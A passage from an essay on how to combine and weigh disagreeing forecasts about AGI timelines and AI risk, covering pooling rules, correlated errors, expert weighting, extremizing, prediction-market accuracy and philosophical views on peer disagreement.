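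The humps are right if A and B disagree about a yes-or-no question. Perhaps A thinks AI research will soon accelerate itself and B thinks it won't. One of them is mistaken, and their disagreement doesn't make 2040 a likely date. Averaging the dates makes more sense if both are extending the same trend and have measured its slope slightly differently, because their errors may cancel. Even so, the averaged forecast here is suspiciously narrow. It gives an 80% chance that AGI arrives within an eight-year window, although the two people's medians are twenty years apart.

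Dates for a given percentile also can't be averaged when someone's probability curve never reaches it. A person who gives a 30% chance that the event never happens has no date by which they consider it 90% likely. A survey can avoid this by asking first whether the event will ever happen and then, if it does, when.

### What the expert panel's 2050 means

The Forecasting Research Institute asked about AGI in this way in Wave 8 of its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026. The event to be forecast was more than half of the panelists agreeing that AGI exists. The survey defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor.

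The median expert gave an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100. Assuming it would, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047.

So 2050 is a conditional median. Multiplying the conditional probabilities by 0.8 gives a 20% chance by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, which puts the unconditional median around 2057. These figures are rough, because the expert who gave the median answer to one question may not have given the median answer to another. The definition is also a little uncertain, because a footnote in the institute's summary refers to outperforming "top human performance", which is a stricter standard than the 90th percentile.

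The three-year gap between experts and superforecasters is small compared with the 26 years between the experts' 25% and 75% dates. But those dates seem to describe a typical expert's own uncertainty, so they don't show whether the experts clustered around 2050 or split into an early camp and a late one.

The institute did not report when the general public expects AGI, but it did report when they expect a nearer milestone, AI that completes eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time. The median superforecaster expected that in 2028, the median expert in 2030 and the median member of the public in 2037.

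Wave 8 has no earlier AGI dates to compare with, but it repeats a question from summer 2025 about how important AI will be by 2040. The question uses a scale devised by Nate Silver, on which level 7 is the technology of a decade, like credit cards; level 8 is the technology of a century, like electricity; and level 9 is the technology of a millennium, like agriculture.

| Group | Average level, summer 2025 | Average level, spring 2026 |
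|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 |

Some individual forecasts changed more than these averages did. About 15% of participants raised their forecast by more than a whole level, and 11% lowered theirs by that much. The gap between experts and superforecasters also fell from 0.36 to 0.17. The two groups could have converged because each separately moved closer to the truth, or because both read the same news.

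### How many opinions are there really?

Pooling helps because people's errors partly cancel, and errors cancel less when people make the same ones. Suppose n people are equally accurate, so that each person's error has variance v, and any two people's errors have correlation r. The error of their average then has variance

v × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

With k people whose errors were unrelated, it would be v / k. Setting the two equal gives the *effective number* of opinions:

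k = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Ten people whose errors correlate at 0.6 therefore count as 10 / 6.4, or about 1.6 people.

| Correlation between errors | Ten people count as | A hundred people count as |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

If the correlation (r) between people's errors is 0.6, a group of any size counts as at most 1 / r, or about 1.67, independent people, so adding ninety people to the first ten adds very little information.

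The r in the formula is the correlation between errors. Two people may agree because both are right, so agreement alone doesn't show that their errors are correlated. A shared source of information is a better reason to suspect that they are.

AI commentators often draw on the same evidence and arguments. Cotra, Mowshowitz and Kokotajlo's group all drew conclusions from METR's November study of Anthropic. If METR overestimated the speed-up, every forecast built on its figure is too early for the same reason. Christiano, Kokotajlo and Erdil also appeared on Patel's podcast within two weeks of each other, and regular guests have heard each other's arguments many times.

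Nobody has measured r for these people, because that would require many resolved questions that they had all answered. It is probably high. Alexander writes that the best forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year, and adding more people to an average does not remove an error they all share.

A dissenter can therefore deserve more than an equal share of the weight. Suppose nine commentators who read the same reports all give 50%, and a tenth, who works from different evidence, gives 10%. The plain average is 46%. If the errors of the nine correlate at 0.8, their estimates together carry about as much information as those of 1.2 independent commentators. Weighting the group at 1.2 and the dissenter at 1 gives an average of 32%. This assumes that the dissenter is as accurate as any one of the others, and disagreement alone is not evidence of that.

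AI forecasters can be even less independent. Good Judgment complains in *Not So Fast* that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with what appear to be market prices, and that nobody has explored whether the top-ranked systems forecast for themselves. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has a reason to raise the point. But if a model copies a market, averaging the two counts the market twice.

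### More forecasters, or better ones?

Extra opinions can also make a pool worse. In Metaculus's summer 2026 contest, a team of the ten best AI systems trailed the ten professional forecasters by 0.26 points per question. Wilson reports that a team of all 274 systems trailed the professionals by 12.08, and that teams of 30 or more did worse than the team of ten.

The professionals still looked stronger on the individual leaderboard, where they took the top four places and six of the top ten. But their team was almost level with the AI team, so the AI systems may have gained more from pooling than the people did.

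In *The influence of ensemble size and composition*, Funk (2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion about forecasts of COVID-19 in Europe. Including more models made the pooled forecast more accurate and more stable, while selecting the better models gave no particular advantage. Diversity among the models had no clear effect either, so a varied group will not necessarily forecast well.

The quality of the forecasters could explain the difference. The COVID-19 forecasts came from modelling teams, most of which presumably knew their subject, whereas a contest with 274 bots is likely to include many weak ones. Adding another forecaster may not help if that forecaster is careless. The public debate seems closer to the bot contest, since anyone can announce a date for AGI on a podcast. A reader who averages every date they find will probably do worse than one who averages the dates of ten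 carefully chosen people.

The contest doesn't show that a team of AI systems would be good at forecasting AI timelines, though. Many timeline forecasts are conditional, usually on nobody slowing down. According to Alexander, the Forecasting Research Institute found about a year ago that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Experts he spoke to think the systems have improved since then but still trail the best superforecasters.

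### Weighting people by their record

Roger Cooke, a mathematician who works on risk, developed the best-known way of giving better forecasters more weight. Analysts have used it on subjects such as nuclear safety and volcanic eruptions. Each expert first answers test questions to which the analyst knows the answers, giving a 5% point, a median and a 95% point for each. The analyst then scores each expert on *calibration*, which is whether the true answers fall inside the expert's ranges as often as they should, and *information*, which is how narrow the ranges are. An expert's weight is the product of the two scores, or zero if their calibration is too poor.

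Multiplying the scores stops experts from gaming either one. An expert who says AGI will arrive "between next year and the year 3000" will probably be right but gets a low information score, while one who names a single month will usually be wrong and receive no weight.

With few test questions, an overconfident commentator can look well calibrated by luck. Someone whose "90%" ranges contain the truth only 60% of the time has a 34% chance of missing at most one question out of five, which would look respectable. The same person has only a 5% chance of missing at most four out of twenty, while a well-calibrated person would do that well about 96% of the time. Most commentators on AI have far fewer than twenty resolved forecasts with stated ranges, and even Todd had only five formal ones to review.

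The weights can change the combined estimate a lot. In the opening example, suppose a scorer gives 60% of the weight to the person with the best record, 30% to the person who said 15%, and 10% to the person with the worst record. The weighted average is 35% if the person who said 50% has the best record, and 10% if the person who said 1% does. When a few lucky answers could have reversed the ranking, moving only halfway from equal weights to these is safer, and gives 28% or 16%.

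Test questions also have to resemble the question that matters. Cooke's experts on volcanoes answer test questions about volcanoes. The resolved questions about AI mostly concern benchmarks and company revenue, and someone can predict those well without knowing whether AI will automate all research by 2030.

### Pushing the answer away from 50%

Suppose three people each start at 50%, and each then finds a separate piece of evidence that raises their estimate to 70%, or odds of 7 to 3. All three pooling rules give 70%. But someone who had seen all the evidence would multiply the three likelihood ratios, get odds of about 12.7 to 1, and conclude 93%. When people hold different pieces of the evidence, the pooled figure is too close to 50%.

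Ville Satopää and colleagues proposed a correction, which forecasters call *extremizing*. It raises the geometric mean of the odds, O, to a power a:

pooled probability = Oᵃ / (1 + Oᵃ)

If a is greater than 1, the result moves away from 50%. In the example above, a = 3 turns 70% into 93%. Satopää and colleagues estimated a from forecasts on geopolitical questions whose outcomes were known.

The right value of *a* depends on how much evidence people share. If the three people had all read the same report, the correct answer would be 70% and *a* should be 1. Commentators on AI share much of their evidence, so the argument for extremizing is weakest for them. Nobody can estimate *a* properly without enough resolved questions, and guessing is risky because the choice can change the answer a lot. In the opening example, *a* = 1 gives 11%, *a* = 1.5 gives 4% and *a* = 2 gives 1.4%.

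Extremizing a timeline also narrows it. The median stays in place, and the rest of the curve moves toward the median. With a = 2, a 30% chance by some early date becomes 16%, and a 70% chance by some later date becomes 84%. The extremized timeline therefore implies more certainty about the date, even though forecasters on this subject have been wrong in the same direction for years.

### What a million pooled forecasts show

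Michael Gilead of Tel Aviv University and four colleagues published a test of pooled forecasts in *PNAS* in 2026. They examined 1,014,122 forecasts from Polymarket, Kalshi, Manifold and Metaculus, covering ten years and twelve subjects. The first three are prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. A contract's price combines the traders' opinions into one probability, with more weight on those who bet more.

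The forecasts were very well calibrated. Events given a probability of p% happened about p% of the time, according to the abstract quoted in *Prediction Markets Are Accurate* (Tabarrok, 2026). The Israeli news site NEWSru.co.il (2026), in *Израильские ученые попробовали ответить на вопрос*, adds that this was already true after the first quarter of a contract's life, when much of the relevant information did not yet exist. *The knowability of the future*, which appears to be a preprint of the study, concluded that the future may be "statistically knowable earlier and more broadly than often assumed". The published abstract is more cautious, with a warning that the platforms offer no certainty about individual events.

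Decker (2026), in *Do Prediction Markets Create Information?*, objects that calibration is a poor standard. In most sports, one team wins and the other loses, so a forecaster who gave every team a 50% chance would be perfectly calibrated and completely useless. Decker prefers the Brier score, which has three parts:

Brier score = miscalibration − resolution + uncertainty

*Resolution* measures how well the forecasts separate events that happen from those that don't. *Uncertainty* depends only on how often such events happen overall. If half of all events happen, a forecaster who always says 50% has no miscalibration and no resolution, and scores 0.25. Another who says 90% for half of the events and 10% for the rest, and is right about those rates, is equally well calibrated but scores 0.09.

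NEWSru.co.il reports that the platforms became more accurate as events approached mainly because they got better at this kind of separation. A calibrated forecast for a distant date may therefore contain little information. None of the resolved questions can have run for more than ten years, so the study can't test a forecast for 2050.

It also found that the platforms gave events in military conflict, international relations and technology probabilities that were too high, and election events probabilities that were too low. The technology error is the opposite of the one in the AI benchmark record, where forecasters expected too little progress. Correcting for the technology error would move AGI forecasts later, while correcting for the benchmark error would move them earlier. Both patterns could be real, because "technology" covers many products that companies announce and then fail to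 deliver on time. Benchmark questions are more relevant to forecasts of what AI will be able to do, and product launches may be more relevant to forecasts of when companies will deploy it.

Betting more money doesn't seem to fix such errors quickly. Decker studied Polymarket traders who won a bet by luck and then bet the winnings in their usual markets. The extra money did not change prices in the short run, so prices did not become more accurate. Decker adds that larger markets may still attract better forecasters over time.

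### When to report the spread instead

One pooled figure is enough when the estimates are close together and based on different evidence. A government comparing the cost of a precaution with the risk it removes also needs one figure, and the average is a reasonable choice. In other cases, a single figure can leave out what a reader most needs to know.

If we put Erdil's probability of a software-only singularity by late 2029 at 15% and Kokotajlo's at 55%, the average is 35% and the geometric mean of odds gives 32%. The two methods nearly agree, but neither man believes a number close to these, and a reader told only "about a third" would not learn what they disagree about.

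The loss is greater when a decision depends on a deadline. Suppose a government will need until 2033 to build a way to check that other countries are obeying limits on AI training. With the invented timelines of persons A and B, averaging the dates gives about a 1% chance that AGI arrives before the government is ready, while averaging the probabilities gives 49%. An official who saw only the pooled date of 2040 would think there were seven years to spare, even though one of the two advisers was nearly certain that AGI would arrive before 2033.

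With two or three forecasters, listing every answer is simplest. For a larger group, a report should include the range covering the middle half of the answers, whether the answers form one cluster or several, and how many forecasters relied on the same source. A reader learns much more from "Ten experts, median 2031, of whom eight cite METR's November study" than from the median alone.

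## How far should a person move toward those who disagree?

Pooling suits someone who is collecting other people's estimates. A person who already has an estimate must also decide how much to change it when a well-informed person disagrees. Philosophers usually study this problem using *epistemic peers*, people who are about equally well informed and about equally likely to be right on the question. Kelly (2006) counts people as peers only if they match in qualities such as intelligence and honesty, and in their exposure to the relevant evidence and arguments.

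### Two answers to a dispute over a bill

In *Epistemology of Disagreement*, Christensen (2007) imagines five friends splitting a restaurant bill. Two of them work out the shares in their heads, and one gets $43 and the other $45. They have done this many times, and when they disagreed, each was right about half the time. Neither is unusually tired or has drunk more wine than the other. Christensen thinks each should now consider the two answers about equally likely.

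The *equal weight view* holds that a peer's conclusion deserves as much weight as one's own. Elga (2007) defends it in *Reflection and Disagreement* with an example. Suppose two equally good spectators judge a long series of horse races, and whenever they disagree, one of them is 70% confident of being right. After a hundred disagreements, that spectator would expect to have been right about 70 times. Elga calls it absurd for them to conclude from this, without checking any results, that they are the better judge.

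In *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, Kelly objects that giving peers' opinions equal weight makes the original evidence irrelevant. Suppose two people share evidence that supports a credence of 20%. One correctly says 20% and the other mistakenly says 80%. Under equal weight both should move to 50%, and they should do the same if the evidence really supported 80%. In another case the evidence supports 30%, but one peer says 70% and the other 90%. They meet and settle on 80%, which under equal weight now counts as reasonable, although neither had good grounds for a high figure. Two overconfident colleagues at an AI company, or two overconfident sceptics, could reassure each other in this way.

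Kelly instead proposes the *total evidence view*, which says people should weigh both the original evidence and the fact that a peer read it differently. Someone who reasoned well should still move, but may move less. He imagines a mathematician who finds a sound proof and shows it to one colleague after another, all of whom say it is flawed. The colleagues are wrong, but the mathematician should become less certain, because people sometimes feel sure of proofs that are flawed.

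That example also points to the main difficulty with Kelly's view. People who have reasoned badly often feel as confident as people who have reasoned well, so both sides of a dispute may decide they are the ones entitled to move less. Christensen adds that before doing the sum, each friend would have said that if they disagreed, they were equally likely to be wrong. They also knew that each would find their own reasoning convincing, so finding it convincing is no reason to change that judgment.

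Kelly replies that peers can examine each other's reasoning, much as someone could open two thermometers to see which is broken. The friends can redo the sum on paper. Checking the reasoning is much harder in debates about AI danger, because people who examine the arguments often disagree about which part is wrong.

Neither view requires anyone to take every answer seriously. If the friend had said $450, more than the whole bill, Christensen and Kelly would both let the other diner dismiss it. Kelly thinks the size of the bill outweighs the friend's opinion. Christensen argues that checking an answer against the total is far more reliable than mental arithmetic, and that the friend probably hasn't checked. But Elga points out that the case changes if the friend finds $43 just as ridiculous, and if each of them has turned out wrong about half the time in such disagreements. Commentators on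 AI often meet the first of these conditions. Someone who finds a 99.9% risk of extinction absurd may be arguing with someone who finds it absurd to have no worries.

The equal weight view is itself a philosophical position, as Weatherson notes, and good philosophers reject it. Christensen told 3:16am, a website that interviews philosophers, that this makes him significantly less confident in his general view that people should move toward their peers. He suspected he was still a bit more confident than that view allows.

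### Is AI danger a tangled dispute?

Elga thinks a person can give peers' opinions equal weight and still keep many convictions about politics and philosophy, because people in tangled disputes often don't regard each other as peers. He describes two friends, Ann and Beth, who disagree about abortion, and also about whether humans have souls and whether doctors may withhold treatment from certain terminally ill infants. Ann thinks Beth is wrong about most of these connected questions, so even before considering abortion, she would expect Beth to get it wrong. If Ann set all these questions aside, she would have too little left to judge Beth's reliability by.

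Elga says people should still listen to opposing arguments with an open mind, though this reply could excuse them for ignoring everyone outside their own camp. When two people share much common ground, he thinks they should move further toward each other than most people do, but he considers such cases only a small portion of disagreements about controversial issues.

Some disputes about AI, like Ann and Beth's, involve many connected disagreements. Most of the disagreements that Koçak and colleagues found between LeCun and Yampolskiy followed from one about how gradually AI will improve. LeCun and Yudkowsky also drew opposite lessons from the Hugging Face break-in, so each could cite the other's reading of it as another sign of bad judgment.

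Kokotajlo and Erdil have much more in common. Both have worked on forecasting AI, they agree that society lacks a sensible plan, and they mean the same thing by a software-only singularity. If they regard each other as peers on that question, giving their estimates equal weight would move Erdil from about 15% and Kokotajlo from about 55% to roughly 35%. On Kelly's view, whichever of them had judged the evidence better could move less than that. Judging by Patel's summary of their conversation, neither moved that far.

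The participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's two-month collaboration also moved little. The final medians were 0.12% for the sceptics and 20% for the other group. Giving the two equal weight would have moved the sceptics far, to about 10% with a plain average or about 1.7% with the geometric mean of odds, so anyone who proposes "meeting in the middle" has to specify a pooling rule.

Elga suggests that before thinking a question through, people ask who would probably be right if the two sides disagreed. This test is easier to apply to many of the specific questions about AI danger than to the debate as a whole. Given the forecasting records, Narayanan should probably expect Kokotajlo to predict more accurately when AI will gain a new ability, but he has no similar reason to defer on how quickly companies will use it. Someone who applies the test only to p(doom) will usually find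 that people who share their own p(doom) look most reliable.

### Modesty and its critics

*In defence of epistemic modesty* (Lewis, 2017) goes further than Elga. Lewis argues that in virtually all cases people should give their own conviction no more weight than that of one other peer, and less than an expert's. In his example, Adam and Beatrice argue at length about whether a tree is an oak. Adam ends up 80% confident that it is, and Beatrice 40%. An outsider who knows only their estimates and that they are equally good judges should say 60%. Over thousands of such trees, averaging would produce smaller errors than always favouring either one. Lewis thinks Adam and Beatrice should say 60% as well. Adam's reasons are already part of his 80%, so if he adjusts the average toward his own view, he counts them twice.

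On most subjects, Lewis recommends finding the relevant experts, believing them if they agree, and having little confidence in any answer if they don't. He asks anyone who thinks the experts are biased, "How are you better?" Showing that AI researchers' careers bias them isn't enough if the critic has a similar bias or knows less about AI.

Lewis suggests a test for people who believe they have found something the experts missed, which is to make it public and see how many experts change their minds. Yudkowsky's arguments have been public for many years. Hinton and Bengio are now deeply concerned, but the median researcher in AI Impacts' 2023 survey put the risk far lower than Yudkowsky does, and the Forecasting Research Institute's sceptics hardly changed their minds after studying the case. By this test, the case for danger deserves serious attention but is less conclusive than Yudkowsky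 believes. The test is imperfect, because many of the surveyed researchers may never have studied Yudkowsky's arguments.

In *Inadequacy and Modesty*, the opening of his book *Inadequate Equilibria*, Yudkowsky (2017) argues that how far to defer to an accepted answer depends on the incentives of whoever produced it. A $20 bill on a quiet street may well be real, but one that has lain on the floor of Grand Central Station for hours is probably fake, because someone would have picked up a real one. For the same reason, Yudkowsky doesn't trust his own hunches about Microsoft stock. Thousands of skilled people compete to find errors in share prices, and when they trade to profit from an error, they correct the price.

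He did trust himself to judge that the Bank of Japan was creating too little money. Its governors earned no bonus when the economy grew, and no outsider could make money by correcting their policy, so a costly mistake could last for years. He had also read economists whose earlier predictions had held up. He writes that the economy grew by 2.3% when the bank changed course. A later forum post, *Noting an error in Inadequate Equilibria*, disputes the example and argues that the error undermines a key point of the book. If the bank never really carried out the policy he favoured, his judgment has not been tested.

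Yudkowsky also admits to some contrarian mistakes. He endorsed a theory of obesity that he now considers badly wrong, and he lost money to a friend who bet that AI would improve faster on certain measures than Yudkowsky expected.

Nobody can collect on a correct forecast of extinction, so extinction forecasts are more like the Bank of Japan's decisions than like stock prices. That is a good reason not to treat the median p(doom) like a share price. But Yudkowsky won't be paid for accuracy either, so he still has to answer Lewis's question. Forecasts of AI companies' revenue are more like stock prices, because investors can profit from spotting mistakes in them.

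### Three changes of mind

When a commentator publicly changes their mind, how much that should sway others depends on whether the change came from events, from an argument, or from the people around the commentator.

#### Patel

Early in 2026, Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away, but by November he expected it by 2030. He attributes the change partly to three months of debates on and off his podcast. He also describes how quickly AI improved at mathematics. In 2023 models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, in 2025 they won a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad, and in 2026 one solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. More direct evidence came from METR's study of Anthropic and from the figures OpenAI and Anthropic published about their own use of AI.

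Patel argues from the mathematics to his forecast. Mathematicians want new ideas as well as proofs, and Patel quotes Ord's observation that there is very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions. AI companies mainly want methods that work, whether or not anyone understands why, so Patel expects persistence and wide knowledge to matter even more in AI research than in mathematics. He notes that AI solved the Millennium problem without being able to ask powerful questions, which is a good reply to anyone who thinks AI needs that ability to do important work. But AI research also requires expensive experiments, and AI working alone fell far short of human researchers in Owen and Bye's test.

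Elga's view also covers disagreements with one's past self. If the Patel of early 2026 would have said 2030 after seeing the results in mathematics and METR's study, that evidence explains the change. But if he had already heard the argument about AI research and rejected it, he should still give his earlier judgment some weight, unless he has since found a mistake in it.

The people around Patel may have influenced his change of mind. Thomas Larsen, a co-author of *AI 2027*, helped him with the essay. But Patel was already surrounded by people who expected AGI soon. In a 2025 interview, he told Erdil that Erdil's timeline was longer than those of most people in San Francisco who think about AI. Social influence alone therefore doesn't explain why Patel changed his mind in the autumn of 2026, when the new evidence appeared.

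#### Erdil

That interview, from April 2025, has the heading "AGI will take another 3 decades", but Erdil's answer was "around 2045", about two decades away, for AI that could do everything a remote worker does. Around the same time, he told Barnett that such AI was about 30 years off. His latest median for full automation is 2040, which is five or 15 years earlier, depending on which statement one starts from. If full automation now includes physical work, which is harder, the real change is larger.

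In 2025 Erdil argued that jobs are more complicated than they look. A travel agent does much more than book flights, and AI couldn't yet book a flight properly. He also described an AI that could explain how to get through a cave in a Pokémon game but got stuck there for 48 hours when it played. His co-founder, Tamay Besiroglu, added that over the previous decade AI had gained a major new ability with roughly every thousandfold increase in computing power, and that the economy might be able to afford only one more increase of about that size. By that reckoning, AI needed several more major abilities but could expect only about one from scaling.

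Besiroglu also said what would change his mind, such as an AI that could download an unfamiliar new game from Steam, an online games shop, and play it to the end. Erdil thought at the time that AI was still very far from this. In November 2026 he expected AI to be able to beat any game on Steam by the following year. Events had most likely convinced him that AI was gaining general skills faster than he had thought. If he already expects AI to succeed, a success should change his view only a little, and a failure should change it more.

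Besiroglu's other example was OpenAI earning $500 billion in revenue, but he said $100 billion would not be a huge surprise. By that standard, the $100 billion that OpenAI and Anthropic together reached in July 2026 is little reason to move.

Erdil still doubts that there will be an intelligence explosion, mainly because he sees too little evidence that AI could keep improving itself with a fixed supply of computing power. His shift is therefore good evidence that AI's abilities are growing faster than a careful sceptic expected, but only weak evidence for Kokotajlo's view of what happens next.

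#### The experts in *Defense One*

Croxton (2026) reported in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, published by the defence news site *Defense One* on November 19, that experts say superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as next year. They argue that AI is speeding up research and might create a runaway loop. Admitting a serious mistake can hurt an expert's reputation, so it carries more weight than repeating an old opinion. But "may arrive" could mean 5% or 50%, and a reporter has less reason to quote experts who haven't changed their minds.

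The article came out two weeks after METR's study and six days after Patel's essay. If the experts were reacting to the same study as Patel, their changes of mind are largely one piece of evidence.

Commentators can make such overlaps easier to spot by reporting two numbers, one for their own impression and one for the belief they hold after taking their peers' views into account. Commenters on a forum copy of *In defence of epistemic modesty* draw this distinction. Suppose one person's impression is 20% and another's is 60%, and after talking they both announce 40%. A listener might think they had reached the same answer independently. If they also reported their impressions, the listener would know they had read the evidence very differently.

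### When a change of belief changes the decision

Christensen describes two doctors who study the same patient and disagree about which of two theories explains the symptoms. One puts 65% on the first theory and 35% on the second, and the other does the reverse. Each theory calls for a different treatment, and the treatment for the first is excruciatingly painful. At 65%, the better chance of saving the patient's life justifies the pain. If both doctors move to 50%, and each treatment works equally well when its theory is right, the painful one no longer offers a better chance of saving the patient, so a shift of 15 percentage points reverses the first doctor's decision.

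In other cases, a much larger shift in credence doesn't change which policy a person should support. Kokotajlo and Erdil both support making a serious plan for superintelligence, although one of them thinks an explosion is several times as likely as the other does. They agree because making a plan takes little effort compared with the harm it might prevent.

In the invented figures from earlier, Kokotajlo's overall risk of disaster is 32% and Erdil's is 16%. If a precaution would halve the risk in either case, then by Kokotajlo's estimate it is worth 16% of what a disaster would destroy, and by Erdil's it is worth 8%. If both moved to the midpoint of 24%, they would both value it at 12%.

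| Cost of the precaution, as a share of what a disaster would destroy | Kokotajlo at 32% | Erdil at 16% | Both at 24% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | For | For | For |
| 10% | For | Against | For |
| 14% | For | Against | Against |
| 20% | Against | Against | Against |

If Erdil and Kokotajlo moved toward each other, a vote would change only in the two middle rows. Erdil would support the precaution at a cost of 10%, and Kokotajlo would stop supporting it at 14%.

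People can also oppose a precaution for reasons unrelated to the size of the risk. One argument against pausing now, which Patel quotes at the start of the November episode, is that people still wouldn't understand what is at stake. Someone who accepts that argument could fully adopt Kokotajlo's credence and still want to delay a pause. To change that person's mind, Kokotajlo would need evidence about how the public and governments would use a pause. Another argument about how fast AI is improving might not help.
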